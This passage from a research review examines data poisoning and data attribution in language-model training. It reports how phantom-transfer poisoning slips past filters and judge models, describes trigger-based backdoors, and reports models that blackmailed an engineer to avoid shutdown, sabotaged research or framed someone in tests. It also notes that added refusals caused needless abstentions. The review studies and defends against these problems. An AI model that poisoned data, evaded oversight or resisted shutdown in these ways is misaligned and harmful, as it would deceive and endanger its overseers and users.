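*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on pretraining and includes such a comparison. The researchers pretrained small models on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred an answer favouring that company to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The token counts are calculated from the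 40 training tokens per parameter that the researchers used.

| Model size | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase after pretraining | Increase after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

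Graf and colleagues describe the doses as shares, but the number of poisoned tokens predicts the increase after pretraining better. A tenfold difference in share hardly mattered when the number of tokens was about the same. The pattern that Souly and colleagues found thus extends to a simple preference, although larger models may also need fewer examples, which would have the same effect on the results in the table.

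However, the preference was much weaker than the malfunction. In the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), about 520,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. That is slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed to make a model ten times larger write gibberish. After SFT on clean data, only 2.3 points of the increase remained.

It is unclear whether the fading would continue in full-sized models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of preference, found a consistent bias even after alignment training. Both studies compared pairs of named products or claims. Neither shows how much text it would take to change a model's view on a question such as immigration, which its training data already covers at length.

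The share of bad examples clearly matters for a general change in a model's character, as it did when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad health advice. Good advice competes directly with bad advice on the same subject.

### Phantom transfer

All these poisoned texts openly express what they teach, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested data that doesn't. They gave a model a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write brief answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the entity or that a judge model rated as even slightly favourable to it. Most of the remaining answers look completely neutral, such as "59°" in response to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

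Models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the entity. The researchers measured this with 50 questions, such as which religion or leader is the model's favourite. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the entity. Unlike most subliminal learning, the effect passed between model families, for example from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1.

They tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. For some of them, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the entity after training on the filtered or rewritten data.

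| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Remove answers with unusual word frequencies, compared with clean data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Remove answers flagged by a judge model that knows the method and the entity | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Remove answers flagged by a classifier trained on poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
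| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Paraphrasing more than halved the effect for three of the four entities, so Draganov and colleagues understate its benefit when they call even the best reductions marginal. The increase for the United Kingdom may be noise, since each figure comes from 50 questions to a single model. Still, no defence worked for all four entities, and a real defender would not know which entity to look for.

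The word-frequency filters and judge models flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about as many as they flagged in clean data. The test was especially hard for filters because every example was poisoned, so any data left after filtering was still fully poisoned. But the judge model and paraphrasing also failed in a version with a trigger, where half of the data was clean.

The strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, and competition from clean data may explain the difference. Clean answers to everyday prompts teach the model to answer similar prompts neutrally, so they can dilute a faint signal in the poisoned answers.

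### Subtle meaning or a strengthened persona

Draganov and colleagues suggest that the poisoned answers carry a subtle meaning. In pretraining, models may learn similar associations between an entity and certain words or ways of framing a subject, which would explain why the effect passes between model families. For example, in the data favouring the United Kingdom, one list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners". The judge model removed that example, but many fainter traces could remain. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such choices, also had a stronger effect. In one test, training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts made the model name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

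Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found direct evidence of this meaning. They turned each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model and computed

signature = average over all prompts of (vector of the poisoned answer − vector of a clean answer)

They then searched a large vocabulary for the 20 terms closest to the signature and checked whether any was related to the entity. When the clean answers came from the same model that had written the poisoned ones, the method found a related term for 97% of the true entities and falsely flagged 7% of the others. With clean answers from other models, these figures were 57% and 11%. A defender can therefore detect the signal in the text, but only from the whole dataset. The method identifies the topic but not whether the data is for or against it.

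The other explanation is that training strengthens a persona the model already knows, such as a devout Catholic or an admirer of Reagan. Every neutral answer would then be weak evidence about who is writing. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested whether a model that has only been through pretraining can pick up such evidence. For each answer x, the score is

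log P(x | description of persona A) − log P(x | description of persona B)

Amram used this score to distinguish number lists written by a model told to love owls from lists written by one told to love trains. A single list gave an AUC of only 0.62, but adding the scores of 30 lists raised it to 0.96. This is close to the 0.95 one would expect if each list carried a small, independent piece of evidence.

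The method also worked on a model with a hidden goal of harming users and an instruction to act helpfully. The model's answers to everyday dilemmas looked harmless, but by combining 30 of them, the method distinguished it from a normal model with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly which model had written the answers. A pretrained model therefore associates faint features of an answer with a described persona. However, Amram did not train a model on these answers, so the result doesn't show that training on them strengthens the persona.

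An experiment by Draganov and colleagues counts against a simple version of the persona explanation, in which the persona is just a direction in the model's activations. The researchers extracted a direction for the sentiment from a small Gemma model's activations and added it while the model wrote new training data. These answers praised the entity openly and the researchers didn't filter them, so under this explanation they should have transferred the sentiment better than the filtered data had, but they usually did worse. In contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that a single vector accounted for a preference for tigers that Llama 3.1 8B picked up from paraphrased text. The results may differ because Draganov and colleagues trained larger or unrelated models on the small model's text.

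Both explanations could be right, since subtle wording may be how the data conveys a persona. Either way, paraphrasing is an unreliable defence, because a paraphrase can keep the choices that carry the signal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) likewise found that faithful paraphrases can pass on a liking for an animal, though the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

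### Finding a small group of poisoned examples

Attribution does much better when a few examples openly teach the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed representation gradient tracing for this case. For each training example, the method joins two vectors from one layer of the model:

- the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request
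- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation for the first token of the answer, which shows how the activation would have to change to start that answer

The example's score is the cosine between this joint vector and the same vector for a bad answer that the defender has observed.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples, of which 5% were either harmful or contained a trigger. They scored each attribution method by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if the method ranks every poisoned example above every clean one and about 0.05 here for a random ranking. Their method scored at least 0.997 in every case. The best gradient-based method reached 0.728 for harmful examples and 0.113 for triggered ones.

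These near-perfect scores come from an easy task. Every triggered example contained the same trigger as the prompt used to search for it, so searching the text for that trigger would also have found them all. The clean examples were ordinary instructions that did not resemble the harmful ones. Li and colleagues also judged the rankings by known labels, which shows that the method finds planted examples but does not show that removing them repairs the model.

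*DATE-LM* shows how much such look-alikes matter. The benchmark hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data includes safe answers to harmful requests, which developers often add to train models to refuse. The table gives the average AUPRC.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
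| WildGuard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, a gradient similarity method, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Attribution ranked many refusals as unsafe because they deal with the same requests as harmful answers, while the classifier distinguished the two. Representation gradient tracing might do better, since a refusal and a compliant answer usually start differently, but Li and colleagues did not test this. A classifier, however, only detects categories that someone has defined in advance, and no standard safety category covers a fondness for Ronald Reagan.

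### What has to be true for attribution to help

A defender must already know which behaviour to trace. Representation gradient tracing starts from an observed bad answer, and Amram's method needs a description of the suspected persona. Direct questions sometimes reveal the behaviour. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of models that favoured Reagan, and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

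The poison must also be concentrated in a minority of examples that differ from the rest. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 examples carry a faint sentiment, and that a filter removes 1,000 examples, 600 of them poisoned. The poisoned share falls only from 40% to 38%, which would barely weaken an effect that depends on the share. A trigger's effect depends instead on how many poisoned documents remain. If a filter found 150 of the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, it would leave 100, which was too few to work in their experiments. A poisoner who expects the filter can add more documents, but that makes the poison easier to notice.

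Finally, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining must work better than removing random ones. In a small test of this kind in *DATE-LM*, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made a model safer. The phantom transfer study included a random control but did not test influence functions or other gradient-based attribution methods, so nobody knows how well they would work there.

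Opinions may also change too abruptly for influence functions to capture, since these estimate the effect of small changes in the data. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued to pretrain models on false factual claims and found that their answers flipped in sudden steps. A few more examples can flip an answer near such a step but change almost nothing elsewhere.

### Checking sources instead of examples

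A defender can also check where the data came from. This doesn't require knowing the behaviour, and it works as well when every example carries a faint signal as when a few examples are blatant. In phantom transfer, all the poisoned answers came from one model with a hidden instruction. When the same prompts were given to a model without that instruction to make the clean control, the sentiment almost never appeared. Replacing all the answers from a suspect supplier with answers from a trusted model should therefore work where filtering failed.

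For web text, Graf and colleagues recommend handling readers' comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time. They estimate that planted comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in OLMo 3's pretraining data. Current filters judge whole documents, so a planted comment can get through on a page with a good article.

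Source checks also have drawbacks. Discarding a source throws away its good examples, as happened when Xiao and Aranguri dropped whole source models from OLMo 2's preference data. Source records may be missing or false, and a trusted supplier can pass on poisoned data without knowing it. Adding up attribution scores for each source combines the two approaches, and could reveal a supplier whose examples all push slightly in one direction. Even then, Min and colleagues point out about their own audit that unusual answers alone cannot show whether someone manipulated a model or it picked up an ordinary bias. Telling these apart requires independent evidence, such as records of where the data came from.

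## Shaping values on purpose: choosing, rewriting and explaining

Instilling a value is easier than defending a model against poisoned training data, because the developer already knows which behaviour to aim for and can write new examples as well as remove old ones. Attribution could help by showing which existing examples to change. So far it seems to help mainly when the developer changes the answers in those examples, and much less when the developer only changes their weight in training.

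### Abstention: four treatments of the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, researchers mostly at Peking University studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long until AI takes over the world. Like a stance, abstention can show up across many subjects and has a clear opposite, though it isn't a position on an issue.

They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data and scored every example with EK-FAC. The behaviour φ was the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 questions. For each model, they picked the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) at the top of the ranking, which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 at the bottom, which should weaken it.

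The researchers then changed each group in four ways, each time retraining from the same base model with the examples in the same order. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight in the loss, or kept the requests and replaced each answer with either one of 80 stock refusals or one of 20 stock sentences agreeing to help. They did the same to random groups of the same size.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way and were not reliably better than doing the same to random examples. Other weights and group sizes didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting examples moved abstention in the intended direction, whether the goal was more abstention or less, and generally moved it further when the researchers rewrote more examples. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers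 replaced answers with sentences that decline to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked examples rewritten | Bottom-ranked examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The better of the two ranked groups beat the random one by 10 to 16 percentage points in every model. However, the models became more cautious without becoming more accurate about when to abstain. In OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples left the overall accuracy of decisions to answer or abstain at 70%, so the model gained roughly one needless abstention for every correct one. The researchers consider the needless abstentions a minor problem. The added caution was still fairly specific, growing most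 on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the target set, and much less on questions that are subjective or lack context.

### Why a new answer does more than a new weight

An influence score describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, with its answer left as it is. For a request x with answer y, write the score as

s(y) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

Apart from a factor of 1/N, the formula predicts that deleting the example changes φ by −s(y) and that doubling its weight changes φ by s(y). Replacing the answer with y′ removes one gradient and adds another, so the predicted change is

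s(y′) − s(y)

Some invented numbers show how different these can be.

| | Top-ranked example | Bottom-ranked example | Random example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the original answer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score of an answer that declines | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Change from deletion | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Change from doubling the weight | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change from rewriting | +3 | +5 | +1 |

Deleting an example only removes what it was teaching, which may be very little. Rewriting it can also shift the model strongly in the chosen direction, and the gain is largest when the old answer shifted the model the other way. This fits the results for three of the four models, where the bottom-ranked examples were the better ones to rewrite.

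The researchers checked this by scoring the old and new answers with the same finished model, ∇φ and approximation of H. The new answers scored higher in every group, and the scores of the bottom-ranked examples changed sign and shifted the most. This explains why rewriting is stronger, but not why deletion and doubling sometimes moved abstention the wrong way. More likely causes of that are errors in the scores and the difference between a tiny change of weight and a full training run.

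Surprise may also contribute, because a refusal has a large gradient when the model gave it a low probability. But a stock refusal is just as unexpected after a random request, and rewriting examples with random requests had much less effect, so surprise seems to have a large effect only when the request is relevant.

The ranking doesn't use the new answer, so it must be identifying requests where changing the answer matters. One top-ranked request asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original answer declines because she is fictional. One near the bottom asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the original answer confidently compares them. Both ends of the ranking contain requests related to unanswerability, much as both ends of the refusal ranking for OLMo 2's preference data contained borderline requests. In OLMo 2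 1B, ranking by the absolute value of the score worked nearly as well as ranking by the signed score.

Most other ways of choosing examples for that model, including loss and gradient similarity, performed much closer to random selection. A probe for unanswerability found good examples for teaching the model to answer, but not for teaching it to abstain, probably because many of its top examples already abstained. The researchers did not try having a judge model pick out the unanswerable questions, an obvious and simple alternative that might work just as well for a behaviour this easy to describe.

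The rankings carried over between models better than those for bad career advice did. OLMo 2 1B and 7B shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Using the 1B model's scores to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models also generally worked better than choosing at random. The rankings may have carried over better because only some of these 64,000 examples concern unanswerable questions, so the same relevant examples can stand out in different models. Every piece of career advice, by contrast, taught nearly the same thing.

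### Safety refusal

The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's scores on two tests, where a higher score means safer.

| Treatment of 1,600 examples | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Top-ranked examples deleted | 0.825 | 0.784 |
| Top-ranked answers replaced with refusals | 0.859 | 0.880 |
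| Random answers replaced with refusals | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| Top-ranked answers replaced with agreement | 0.416 | 0.334 |
| Random answers replaced with agreement | 0.631 | 0.346 |

Rewriting again had a far larger effect than deletion, but choosing the examples by attribution explains only part of it. Rewriting random examples caused about half of the drop in safety on HarmBench and nearly all of it on WildJailbreak, where it hardly mattered which examples received the 1,600 agreeable sentences. These sentences also contain no actual help, for example "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." A model that has learned to say only this may count as unsafe without giving any harmful help.

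Adding refusals to the top-ranked examples also lowered the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252. The researchers blame the drop on their broad set of target prompts and say the method needs refinement before anyone uses it for safety.

They also expect rewriting to work best for behaviours with clear supporting and opposing answers. A stock sentence can express abstention after almost any question, but teaching values like compassion or fairness requires rewriting each answer to suit its request, because no single sentence shows them in every context.

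### Penalising toxic text

Another option is to leave the text in place and train the model against it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) did this in *IF-GUIDE* to reduce toxicity, meaning hateful, violent or demeaning language. They first tried ordinary filtering on a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxic completions reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity.

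They found that many high-scoring documents were full of harmless common words, because any English text helps a model to write English, toxic or not. To correct for this, they subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions from that of toxic ones:

s = −(∇φ_toxic − ∇φ_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

They also scored each token separately, since a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. They then selected 2% of all tokens, starting with documents in which high scores were dense and including the tokens on either side of each high-scoring one. During training, the selected tokens count in reverse:

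loss = −(sum of log p over the other tokens) + λ(sum of log p over the selected tokens)

Their experiments use λ = 1, which changes a selected token's weight from 1 to −1. This is twice the change that deleting the token would make, just as swapping the labels in a preference pair makes twice the change of deleting the pair.

The table shows the results for a model with a billion parameters. Coalson and colleagues sampled 25 completions of each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic completion. Reward-augmented decoding leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to steer it away from toxic words as it generates text.

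| Method | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Remove documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 13.8% | not measured |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The penalty raised perplexity by 19% here and by 29% in a Llama model of similar size. The form of the loss may be part of the reason, because the penalty pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less likely, so the push never stops during training. When Coalson and colleagues applied the penalty while further training finished models, toxicity fell by a similar amount, but perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

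The table doesn't show how much of this success comes from attribution. The filters removed whole documents, while the new method penalised individual tokens, so they differ both in how they choose text and in what they do with it. Penalising tokens picked out by a toxicity classifier would separate the two effects. Scores from the smallest model worked about as well as scores from larger ones, but all the models were trained from scratch on the same text.

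### Past influence and future usefulness

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, November 2026), a position paper without new experiments, argues that the examples attribution identifies as influential in past training may not be the ones a developer should show a model next. The examples that built an ability may add little once the model has it. Others that have contributed nothing so far may become useful after the model has learned what they depend on.

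They therefore define the value of a change to the data relative to the model's current state, the rest of the data and the amount of training left. The same example can have a high value early in training and none later. Lee and colleagues found that an example's influence can even change sign during training. The abstention experiment largely avoids this problem because every run started from the same base model. A developer still faces it when using scores from a finished model to choose data for that model's next stage of training.

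Matlin and colleagues suggest using attribution to discover which property makes some examples useful, then turning that property into a rule that can select new data with little compute. They also warn that a change to the data can help even if the reason for making it was wrong. In their view, *IF-GUIDE* leaves open whether its selection would work on a different body of text, or beat a lightweight token classifier once the compute used for attribution is counted. They say their position would be refuted if rules derived from attribution failed to beat simpler selectors on new data at the same total compute.

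### Advice, documents and stories for Claude

Developers can also search directly for a useful property by writing several datasets and comparing the models trained on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in tests with fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In each test, the model acts as an autonomous agent and can reach its goal by acting unethically. The next table gives averages across three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

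The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the tests, keeping only answers in which the model resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. To improve the answers, the team added an instruction about values while the model wrote them, then removed it before training. In the new answers, the model more often discussed the ethics of the situation as well as making the right choice.

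In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice in an ordinary conversation. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The model's answer follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
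| Scenarios like the tests, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with 1/28 of the data, although the advice involved no tools and no danger to the model. It also gave the best overall score on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests mainly improved scores on those tests, which Kutasov and colleagues consider risky because it hides a problem without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models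 differ in many other ways, so the controlled runs are better evidence.

Most of the benefit came from rewriting the answers. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude revised each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, barely better than with no added data. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%. As in the abstention experiment, what the model learned depended heavily on the answers paired with the requests.

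Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action it recommends. Their results are consistent with this, but rewriting an answer can change its length, tone and nuance along with its reasons. Moralised wording alone shifted small models' preferences about animals, so style could account for some of the effect. A cleaner test would remove only the reasons from each answer and keep its recommendation and style.

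The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well, followed by ordinary chat data. A large mixture of both kinds of text reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The comparison model was not trained on the documents, so a run with the same amount of neutral text would show more clearly how much their content contributed. Models that scored better on questions about the constitution's values also tended to do better on the blackmail test, which is some evidence that the content mattered.

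The stories are relevant to the link between science fiction and resistance to shutdown, which Grosse and colleagues found but did not test by retraining. Kutasov and colleagues likewise suspect that Claude learned from fiction how an AI behaves in a dramatic plot, and relied on this where its safety training had gaps. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding good stories reduced the misbehaviour, which supports the idea, but they might have done so even if fiction wasn't the cause.

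The experiments compare whole datasets, so they do not show which examples caused the improvement. A few hundred pieces of advice might have produced most of it, or every piece might have contributed a little. Retraining on random and on top-ranked subsets of the advice, as Paulo and colleagues did with bad advice, could show which happened. Training on good advice made Claude behave better when it acted alone, nearly the opposite of the effect of bad advice to users, which made models hostile on other subjects.

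### How far the lessons carry

Anthropic's later assessment, from December 2026, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice and the stories may be exceptions that the team found after many attempts. Success on three tests and an audit also leaves most situations unexamined.

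*Teaching Claude Why* gives a small example of such narrowness. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn a description of a character without fully applying it to itself, and a developer who asked only about Claude's values would miss the difference.
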